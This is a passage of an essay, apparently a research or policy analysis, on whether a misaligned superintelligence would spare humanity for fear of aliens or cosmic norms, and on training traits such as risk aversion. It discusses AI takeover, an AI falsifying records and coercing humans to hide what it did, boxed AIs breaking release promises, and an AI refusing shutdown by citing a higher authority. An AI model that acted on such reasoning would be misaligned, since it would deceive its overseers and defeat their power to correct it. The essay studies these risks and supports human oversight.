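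As in evidential cooperation, the AI might also treat its decision to spare its makers as evidence that other AIs that think as it does spare theirs. A misaligned AI wouldn't value that for its own sake, but the same reasoning might lead stronger AIs to spare weaker ones, and it could turn out to be the weaker one. Turchin and Denkenberger use functional decision theory to apply a similar idea to humans. Under this theory, you choose as if for everyone who reasons as you do, so a human decision not to kill aliens may mean that aliens who reason the same way won't harm us. However, the AI could also take its own ruthlessness as evidence that ruthless AIs tend to win.

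### What sparing humans would cost

Turchin estimates that an efficient space station would need about 10 tonnes of material per person. A station for everyone alive would weigh about 100 billion tonnes, less than one part in 100 billion of the easily reached solid material in the solar system. He asks for much more, a millionth of the AI's resources. For an AI that controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that would be the energy of 100,000 stars.

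An AI would give up more at first by leaving people on Earth, since the planet contains about half of that solid material. Earth would also need sunlight, but only about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output.

Delay may be an AI's largest loss from sparing humans. An AI that built industry as fast as possible could make Earth unlivable as a by-product. According to a guess in one reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, avoiding this would slow the AI down by about a month. On Ord's figures, a month's delay would put only one part in 60 billion of the affectable universe out of reach. Even on his lowest count, that is about 17 billion stars, far more than the single star that humans need.

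An AI doesn't have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. That is the same share of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light, and Arnault would still say no. Possible aliens matter here because they might give the AI something in return for sparing humans.

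The test for following a cosmic norm, (*p* − *q*)*B* > *c*, applies here too, with *p* and *q* as the chances that keeping living humans is rewarded or punished. Count everything the AI could hope to control as 1, and add two terms: *h*, the chance that humans ruin the AI's plans completely, and *s*, the share of the benefit *B* that the AI could get from a stored record of humanity instead. If storage costs almost nothing, the AI should keep living humans when

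(*p* − *q*)(1 − *s*)*B* > *c* + *h*

Suppose *B* is 1% of everything the AI could control and *c* is the loss from a month's delay. The table shows how large *p* − *q* has to be:

| Chance that humans ruin the AI's plans | If a record brings no benefit | If a record brings 90% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 in 600 million | 1 in 60 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
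| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | No chance is high enough |

If humans were harmless, a minute chance of a reward would be enough reason for an AI to spare them. But even a small danger from humans would matter far more to the AI than the resources they use. Turchin accepts that, for a young AI, being switched off would be a billion times worse than losing the atoms in human bodies. He replies that trying to kill everyone would provoke resistance, and that the AI could make itself indestructible instead. After that it would have little to fear. The dangerous period comes earlier, when the AI may also be least able to think about aliens it might meet in hundreds of millions of years.

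The possibility of storing humans as data is just as serious a problem. Turchin argues that an AI should wait because it can always kill humans later but can't undo their extinction. He gives the same answer to the objection that a reward for killing humans is as likely as a reward for sparing them. But a good enough record would let the AI bring humans back, and Turchin thinks a few milligrams of advanced storage could hold the data. If the AI must kill, he asks it to freeze or scan people's brains first. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly suggest leaving information about humanity in cold craters at the Moon's poles so that aliens might one day resurrect us.

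### Whether aliens would find out or care

If the first meeting is 200 million to 2 billion years away, the AI would have plenty of time to destroy the evidence and invent a different history. It could create new humans from stored data shortly before the meeting and present them as survivors. If it had kept real humans, it could force them to look happy.

Aliens might examine an AI's memory to find out whether it had lied about sparing humans. But if they could do that, they could probably examine its goals too, and they would learn less from how it had treated humans. Supporters of the argument reply that an AI that had really spared its makers would welcome inspectors and keep durable records. That helps only if false records are harder to make than true ones.

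The aliens might also not care how the AI treated humans. Countries sometimes object to how others treat weaker creatures, as Australia has with Japanese whaling, but such objections rarely decide how countries deal with each other. Some of the aliens could themselves be misaligned AIs that had killed their makers, with no obvious reason to punish another AI for doing the same. Others might prefer a ruthlessly efficient partner.

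Turchin also relies on the possibility that the AI is in a simulation, perhaps run by aliens who are testing how it treats humans. In that case the reward or punishment could come at any moment, which might influence a young AI more than the prospect of meeting aliens in the distant future. Soares sees no reason to expect the simulators to reward kindness, since they might as easily reward an AI for being good at achieving its own goals.

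### Why decision theory doesn't make an AI generous

Soares argues that an AI following a decision theory that favours cooperation would cooperate only when doing so got it more of what it wanted. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" on it, the AI would normally defect, because the rock does the same thing whatever the AI chooses. Some people hope that following such a theory would lead a superintelligence to share the universe with humans, which Soares considers a misunderstanding of the theory.

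He thinks humans would probably be like the rock. Suppose people have locked an AI in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They study it, decide there is a 50% chance that it will keep its word, and let it out. They would also have released an AI that planned to cheat, and that AI would end up with twice as much. The AI has a reason to keep its word only if people's decision to release it depends on what that particular AI would later do. Anyone who understood an AI that well could probably build one that shared human goals, and so wouldn't need to bargain.

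Soares doesn't think asking for less would solve this, because he expects a superintelligence to be able to become almost certain that humans hadn't understood it. He estimates that one star system is about 10^-24 of the reachable resources, so to justify refusing them one, the AI would need to put the chance that they had understood it below about 10^-24. That level of certainty requires evidence equivalent to about 80 coin tosses.

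Aliens could still offer the AI something in exchange for sparing humans, but the offer would have to be worth more than what the AI could gain by using the humans' resources itself. Soares adds that distant civilisations that wanted to do good could usually do more with the same resources where a friendly AI was already in charge. He thinks an AI might scan human brains before killing everyone and later trade the scans to kind aliens, who might give the people somewhere to live. In that case, humans would owe their survival to the aliens' compassion and not to any bargain with the AI.

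One reply is that evidential cooperation requires only a theory that recommends cooperating with a near copy, not a full theory of this kind. The AI could then be cooperating with other AIs, so it wouldn't matter that humans can't read its mind. But those AIs would have to want humans to survive, or at least want AIs in general to spare their makers, and it isn't clear why misaligned AIs would.

Another reply is that an AI trained on human writing may care about people a little, as people care a little about wild animals. A slight preference could be enough, even if there are no aliens, because sparing humans takes so few resources. Soares thinks getting an AI to be kind is about as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

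### How much protection this offers

Even if the argument worked, the AI might keep very few people. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a counter-letter to Miller and colleagues' appeal of the same main title, gives reasons not to preserve humanity. It accepts some of the arguments as reasons to keep some humans, but not to keep anywhere near today's numbers. A small group would be enough for study or trade, and Turchin estimates that it would need a space base of only a few thousand tonnes.

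Humans spared because of possible aliens might not have lives worth living. A reader commenting on Miller and colleagues' appeal worries that such arguments reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of suffering. An AI that wanted a good reputation would have some reason to treat humans well, at least where others could see, but one that wanted them as research subjects might not. If an AI feared humans, it could keep them alive but take away their technology and freedom to make them less dangerous.

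Turchin guesses that his message, or a better one, would have around a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer. If there were a 40% chance of a misaligned AI taking over, the message would help in 0.4% of all cases. He hopes that many weak arguments will add up. If 40 independent arguments each had a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one did. But his arguments aren't independent, because an AI that ignored very small probabilities would reject many of them at once. He also expects the message to fail with an AI that wrongly believes it is already benevolent, and mostly to fail with AIs fighting each other for control of the world.

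He calls it "the last level of our defense", for use only after people have failed to prevent or delay dangerous AI, give it the right goals, catch it turning against them and keep it confined. More recent supporters also claim only that the argument might buy time. It works only if the AI is patient, takes unlikely events seriously and thinks about aliens before it does anything irreversible. If the AI later established that no stronger civilisation could ever reach it, it would lose much of its reason to keep humans alive.

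## Preparing advanced AI for other civilisations

Turchin's message is meant to change an AI's mind after people have lost control of it. Developers could do more by choosing its traits while they can still test and retrain it. If the AI or its successors may one day have alien neighbours, the most useful traits seem to be a limited desire for resources, skill in bargaining, a lack of spite, resistance to extortion and a willingness to change plans when the evidence changes.

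### A limited appetite

Bostrom is interested in resource-satiable goals because two civilisations that would be content with part of the available resources have less to fight about than two that each want everything. His test is a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. Both options give one galaxy on average, so an AI that values every galaxy equally would be indifferent between them. An AI that values galaxies by the square root of their number would choose the certain galaxy, which is worth 1 to it, over the gamble, which is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Bostrom suggests that a cosmic host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about what it wants, and that a satiable goal might be easier to build than full alignment with human wishes.

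Such a goal would make a peaceful division easier to agree on. In the earlier example, A would win a war against B 60% of the time and the war would destroy 30% of the disputed galaxies, so a peaceful division has to give A between 42% and 72% of them. If both sides instead value galaxies by the square root of the number they get, A would accept as little as 25% and B as little as 11%. A's share could then be anywhere from 25% to 89%, which leaves far more room for mistakes about who is stronger.

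But valuing each extra galaxy less than the last is a disadvantage when only one side does so. If A's utility grows with the square root of the number of galaxies it holds and B wants everything, the Nash solution gives A 47% of the galaxies instead of 57%, because A is more averse to gambling on war. If both have square-root values, A gets about 58%.

Limiting how much an AI wants also doesn't remove the fear that leads to a first strike. An AI that needs only one galaxy wants to avoid destruction as much as an AI that wants them all, so striking first becomes worthwhile at the same level of danger. It might even fill other galaxies with weapons to protect its own.

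Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a case for limited appetites that doesn't depend on aliens. A misaligned AI with nothing to lose may rebel, so its developers could pay it to cooperate. If the AI values all resources equally and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to value wealth roughly according to

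*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αw*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and *α* sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. With *α* = 0.01, an AI that sees a 51% chance of its developers keeping their word would prefer a promise of $394 to a 50% chance of ruling the universe. Spread over time, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

The formula suits an AI with copies in many galaxies because independent gambles that are each unattractive under it are also unattractive as a whole. Under many other kinds of caution, a million copies might all agree to take a favourable gamble, because their good and bad luck would average out. An AI could also have billions of years to reconsider its preferences, but Forethought thinks it would be unlikely to reason its way out of these ones, since they are consistent and no series of bets can exploit them.

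Paying an AI won't work at a distant frontier, where nobody from Earth could deliver the payment, although probes could still carry the AI's preferences there. Payment also fails with any AI that is more certain of winning a rebellion than of being paid.

A limited appetite can cause other problems. An AI that is too cautious will steal $10 if it is almost certain to get away with it, even when honest work would probably earn it more. It may also be easy to bribe. Forethought points out that an AI which trusts its developers slightly more than it trusts an outsider will refuse the outsider's offer of the whole universe. But an outsider could benefit from the same effect. If the AI saw a 52% chance of an alien envoy keeping its word, the envoy could outbid the developers' $394 with about $330.

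The worst case is an AI that is equally cautious about human welfare. Forethought warns that it might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent one. The possibility of cruel aliens would always give such an AI a reason to act this way. Forethought advises against combining this kind of caution with a goal of simply maximising welfare.

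### Whether training can produce it

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to give this attitude to risk to four language models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote "constitutions", short first-person descriptions of an agent for which extra money and computing power quickly lose their value. One copy of each model read the text, and a second copy learned to behave like the first without seeing the text.

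All four models behaved cautiously when they could read the text, but Gemma learned it through training much more readily than Qwen. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the gamble inside a larger task, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original question format. For Gemma, training on the original format worked at least as well.

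This caution can mean giving up large expected gains. In one test question, an AI with $70,000 in the bank chooses between a gamble worth about $14,000 on average and one worth about $679,000. The correct answer is the $14,000 gamble. People wouldn't want an AI to invest their savings this way, but Forethought replies that owners could reward it for taking sensible risks with their money, as hedge funds do with cautious traders.

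Training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that was close to a toss-up. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which would be a serious fault in an AI that had to keep treaties when any punishment for cheating was millions of years away.

Developers can't assume that their models start with the same dispositions. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that models differ systematically in how cautiously they act on the same belief about a risk. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, some of which no developer seems to have chosen. It adds that people put immense effort into measuring models' capabilities but comparatively little into measuring their preferences.

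The largest doubt is whether risk aversion learned from small gambles would last when the stakes are as large as a galaxy. A reader commenting on *Risk-Averse AIs* would be surprised if it carried over to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. The reader also finds it odd to expect that people could fail to stop an AI from wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, yet succeed in making it cautious about doing so. The reply is that nobody can be sure the approach would work, but the chance is high enough to be worth pursuing. This is a reasonable argument for running experiments, but not for relying on an AI's risk aversion.

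### Bargaining, spite and extortion

An AI that would accept a modest share still has to reach an agreement. It would need to judge the other side's strength, recognise a bluff and avoid committing itself before it knows what the other side has already promised. But an AI with these skills could also use them on the people who oversee it.

An advanced AI would also have to decide whom to trust. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. One of its measures is how often two models give the same answers to questions about decision theory. Two models that answered at random would still agree about 34% of the time, so a modest score means little. An AI that cooperated with anyone who gave answers like its own would be easy to fool, since a hostile stranger could learn which answers to give.

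Spite, the wish to see others lose for its own sake, is dangerous even in tiny amounts. In the extortion example, A lost 2% of the prize by carrying out a threat that did B harm worth half of it. If A valued B's losses at 4% of their size, the harm would be worth 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 of the prize to A, exactly offsetting A's own loss. Above 4%, A would have a reason to harm B even without making a demand. An AI might become spiteful through training in zero-sum contests.

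Removing spite from an AI could make its threats less credible. It would still have to punish cheats, but others might doubt that it would accept the losses from doing so if punishment brought it no satisfaction. Announcing penalties in advance and ending them when the cheating stops would make its threats more convincing and feuds less likely.

Firmness against extortion also has a downside. In the same example, B gave in to 70% of threats and lost the equivalent of 0.22 of the prize for each threat it received. If B gave in only 15% of the time, threatening it would no longer be profitable, but B would lose 0.44 for each threat still made. Firmness therefore reduces B's total losses only if it cuts the number of threats by more than half.

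Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, could reduce that downside. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that, unlike a commitment never to give in, they don't harm the other side and don't require anyone to work out who has the stronger position. A developer could combine the two methods, so that the AI responds to threats against the surrogate as it normally would to any threat, but gives in less often to threats against what it really values. If the other side ignored the surrogate and threatened what the AI really values, though, giving in less often would make those threats more likely to be carried out.

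### Openness to correction

All of these designs rest on guesses about civilisations we have not met, so the AI should be able to revise them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes five principles that reflective, cooperative minds anywhere might adopt. One is caution, which means preferring reversible choices and avoiding permanent arrangements. The others are to keep beliefs accurate, give some weight to every being whose welfare matters, make preventing extreme suffering the first priority, and cooperate with others to the extent that their choices are linked to one's own.

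The list is meant to be minimal, yet Yudkowsky's Babyeaters would refuse to put preventing extreme suffering first. It is therefore an unreliable guide to what aliens will do. It works better as a description of the AI that people might want to send, because each principle has a justification on Earth.

An AI's openness to changing its mind conflicts with its ability to make commitments, because a treaty partner needs it to keep its word even if it later decides that it made a bad deal. The AI could keep its promises fixed while its beliefs stay open, for example by stating in each promise which discoveries would end it, though each added exception makes the promise less valuable to the other side.

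An AI that changes its mind easily is easy to deceive, since other civilisations could supply false evidence. To guard against this, it could wait to change its mind until many outposts had independently checked a claim. Across a galaxy this might take 100,000 years or more, which is acceptable for a decision about values but too slow during an attack.

### What to settle before probes leave

A new order can reach a fleet's destination before the fleet does only if people send it within

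*L* (1/*v* − 1/*c*)

years of the launch, where *L* is the distance in light years and *v* the fleet's speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, this gives:

| Speed of the fleet | Time left to change its orders, 100 light years away | Time left to change its orders, 10 million light years away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 100 years | 10 million years |
| 90% | 11 years | 1.1 million years |
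| 99% | 1 year | 101,000 years |
| 99.9% | 5 weeks | 10,000 years |

Probes travelling to another galaxy could receive better rules long before they arrived, if they were built to accept updates. The procedure for changing the rules therefore matters more than the initial rules. A probe that accepted any order with the right code would be safe only if the code stayed secret, for up to millions of years. Refusing all orders would avoid this risk but leave any mistakes in the original rules uncorrected.

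A probe needs some rules before launch because it might meet another civilisation on the way. These rules of contact would cover what it may reveal about Earth, whether it may run a program it receives, which borders it may accept and what counts as an attack. They could also apply to simpler life. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that cosmic norms might forbid contaminating or settling a moon in our solar system that has simple life. That rule could matter within decades, and people who value alien microbes or want to study them have reason to adopt it even if no cosmic norm requires it.

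Limits on the replication of probes have to survive the 37 rounds of doubling needed to fill a large galaxy, which would produce about 137 billion copies. If each act of copying has a one in a trillion chance of deleting the limit, there is a 13% chance that at least one probe ends up without it, and that probe could outbreed all the others. If a second system inspected every copy and caught 99.9% of the faults, the chance would fall to about one in 7,000. But the inspections would slow the expansion, so rivals with no limits could take the space first.

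A stricter rule could cap the energy that any settlement controls, to keep weapons such as one that triggers vacuum decay out of reach. But nobody knows how much energy such a weapon would need, or whether one is possible. Settlements could also get around the cap by pooling their energy. Whoever enforced the cap would have to be stronger than all of them, which would create a new danger.

People would also have to decide who may make promises on Earth's behalf. The current declaration on replying to aliens calls for international consultation but doesn't cover probes. If one country's envoy agreed to a border and another country's ships crossed it without knowing, the aliens would conclude that they can't rely on promises from Earth. The simplest remedy is a rule that an envoy may make promises only for those who sent it and must tell the aliens about this limit. An envoy that spoke for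 everyone could offer much more, but some group on Earth would have to control it, and rivals would fight over that control.

### Rules now or wiser successors

The case for waiting is strong. People in a thousand years, with the help of superintelligent advisers, should know far more about physics, bargaining and probably aliens. If nobody launches anything before then, few of these rules are needed, and a thousand years of delay would lose almost none of the affectable universe. Getting everyone to wait would be difficult, because whoever launches first would make the choices for the rest.

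Ignorance can also make agreement easier. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* explains that parties who dislike risk can often gain by agreeing to share before they know who will do well, as people do when they buy mutual insurance. For example, two countries might expect one of them to end up with 64 galaxies and the other with 16, with even odds of being either. If each values its galaxies at the square root of their number, the gamble is worth 6 to each, while a promise to take 40 each is worth about 6.3. Once they know the outcome, the country with 64 has no reason to sign. It might also break an earlier promise, so the agreement would need enforcement.

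Similarly, Bostrom worries that better-informed successors might ignore cosmic norms, though he thinks the cosmic host might be content to let them make most decisions if they could be trusted to follow those norms.

Locking in a rule now makes sense if people today are less likely to choose the wrong rule than their successors are to stop caring about it. A few simple prohibitions, such as a ban on unlimited copying, probably meet this condition. A formula for dividing galaxies with aliens does not, because people today know almost nothing that would help them choose one.

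Detecting aliens could disrupt any plan to delay building superintelligence. *What can we say about the cosmic host* finds it unclear whether such a detection should make people speed up work on superintelligence or slow it down. Governments might race to build one out of fear, even if the aliens were millions of light years away. They would lose very little by agreeing beforehand to hold off for a few years, since no reply or fleet could arrive from that distance in that time unless it was already on its way.

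### Whether to give cosmic norms any weight

*What can we say about the cosmic host* proposes giving cosmic norms a small weight now and more if evidence for them grows. It would do this through a "moral parliament", in which each moral view holds seats according to people's confidence in it. Supporters can argue that giving cosmic norms a few seats has little downside and prevents an AI from committing itself to purely human aims before anyone knows whether such norms exist.

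Opponents fear that an imagined authority could be used to override human oversight. A version of this objection appeared in language models' responses during the critique's experiments: the idea of a cosmic host hides the political question of what people want from superintelligence behind a speculative being. In one conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, even the copy instructed to be more sympathetic to the host ended up agreeing with its critic. This is weak evidence, because developers train such models to support human oversight. But the worry makes sense without it, because an AI that believed in a higher authority could refuse to shut down on the grounds that the authority wanted it to continue, and no one could check whether that was true.

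How much protection a small weight gives depends on how the AI combines the views. If it multiplies each view's weight by what is at stake, keeping one view's weight at 1% gives little protection. An act that harms humans by 1 unit and supposedly benefits the host by a million would score 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99, or about 10,000, so the AI would do it. In a parliament that counts votes, a view with 1% of the votes loses whenever the other members agree, however large the supposed benefit.

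Even a few seats could decide a close vote, so the parliament would also need a rule that no member can take away people's power to correct the AI or switch it off. With that rule, the two sides would have much less to disagree about. Cosmic norms would then have very little influence on the AI's behaviour, but the evidence for them hardly justifies more.

### Language models with a cosmic constitution

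*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, which reported results in March 2026, tested whether language models would follow cosmic norms if told to. Language models played six delegates to a parliament, five representing human ethical traditions and one representing the cosmic host. The delegates amended 37 principles based on a constitution that the AI company Anthropic had published for its models. Another model merged the amendments into two constitutions, one assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and the other a 90% chance.

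The researcher then gave these texts to a range of models as instructions and posed 30 imaginary dilemmas. In each one, the model could put human welfare first, reduce suffering or follow the host's wishes. Most models answered each dilemma three times, so each of them gave 90 answers per text.

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro favoured the host in 18% of its answers. This rate rose by 17 points to 35% with the 90% text and fell by 15 points with the 10% text. With the 90% text, Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose by only 3 points, or about three answers out of 90, and GPT-5.1 favoured the host less often than it did without a constitution. The biggest effect was a 25-point rise for Gemini 3 Pro with a third text, which left out aliens and simulations and replaced them with an instruction to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents.

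This suggests that Gemini was responding to the decision theory and not only to talk of the cosmos. A separate set of Newcomb-like questions supports this, since the 90% text moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards evidential decision theory. It moved Claude Opus 4.5's answers to the same questions by 12 points, although that model had hardly changed its answers to the dilemmas in the host's favour.

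But the third text also left out the 90% text's rule that preventing severe suffering comes before everything else. That rule had led several models to oppose the host in a dilemma about an engine that ran on the suffering of trillions of simulated beings, so removing it could explain some of the 25 points. The project also had no control text of the same length with scrambled reasoning, so the models may have been reacting to the tone of the instructions.

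The dilemmas are another weakness. Language models wrote them, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth. The models that answered were probably trained on many similar stories and may have given the answers that suited the genre. They also sometimes misread the instructions. In two panel discussions, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the 10% text expressed 90% confidence in the host, while the other models quoted the actual wording.

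In another conversation, Gemini raised the best practical objection to a cosmic constitution. If people train an AI to expect other civilisations to cooperate and then send it into a dark forest, it will reveal itself to attackers by trying to negotiate with them.

The results also went out of date quickly. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro the same month. The score of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose by only 12 points under the 90% text, though by 26 under the policy text. Newer models have since replaced all the main commercial systems in the study. The experiments from the following months tested separate traits, such as caution or cooperation with similar agents, and did not repeat the test of deference to a cosmic host.

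The newer work shows why the March results can't predict much about training. In experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, every model followed a constitution given in its instructions, but the Qwen models absorbed far less of it when they were trained on it instead. A model might therefore learn a cosmic constitution through training even if it resists one in conversation, or it might follow one only while the text is present. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* lists follow-up work that could help, including strategic games to test whether models act on what they say, and attempts to find and adjust the reasoning inside a smaller model.

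### Steps that make sense without aliens

Developers can ask whether each step would be worthwhile even if there were no other civilisations. Measuring models' preferences would be, since hidden preferences are dangerous on Earth too. Training models to be free of spite and hard to extort would also be worthwhile, because AIs that work for rival companies and governments may soon have to bargain with each other. Limits on replication and a secure way to update distant probes would protect people from their own machines.

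It is harder to judge whether an AI should want only limited resources. If there are no aliens, an AI content with one galaxy might leave billions of others empty, which would be an enormous loss to anyone who wants as many good lives as possible. Developers could reduce this loss by limiting only what the AI wants for itself, so that it would still settle other galaxies if people asked it to. It is not known whether training can cleanly separate what an AI wants for itself from what it will do for people, and the tests so far have involved only sums of money.

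Training an AI to defer to a cosmic host fails the test. If there is no host, deference gains nothing and gives the AI an excuse to ignore people. If there is one, an honest, restrained and correctable AI would already do most of what Bostrom guesses the host would want. Special training in negotiating with aliens also fails the test, and it can wait until we know something about them.

Some of these steps are also more urgent than others. Developers are already shaping the preferences of AI systems, so research on appetite and spite is useful now. Rules of contact and limits on replication can wait until someone is close to building a self-replicating probe, as long as other countries and companies have agreed by then not to launch one without those rules and limits.
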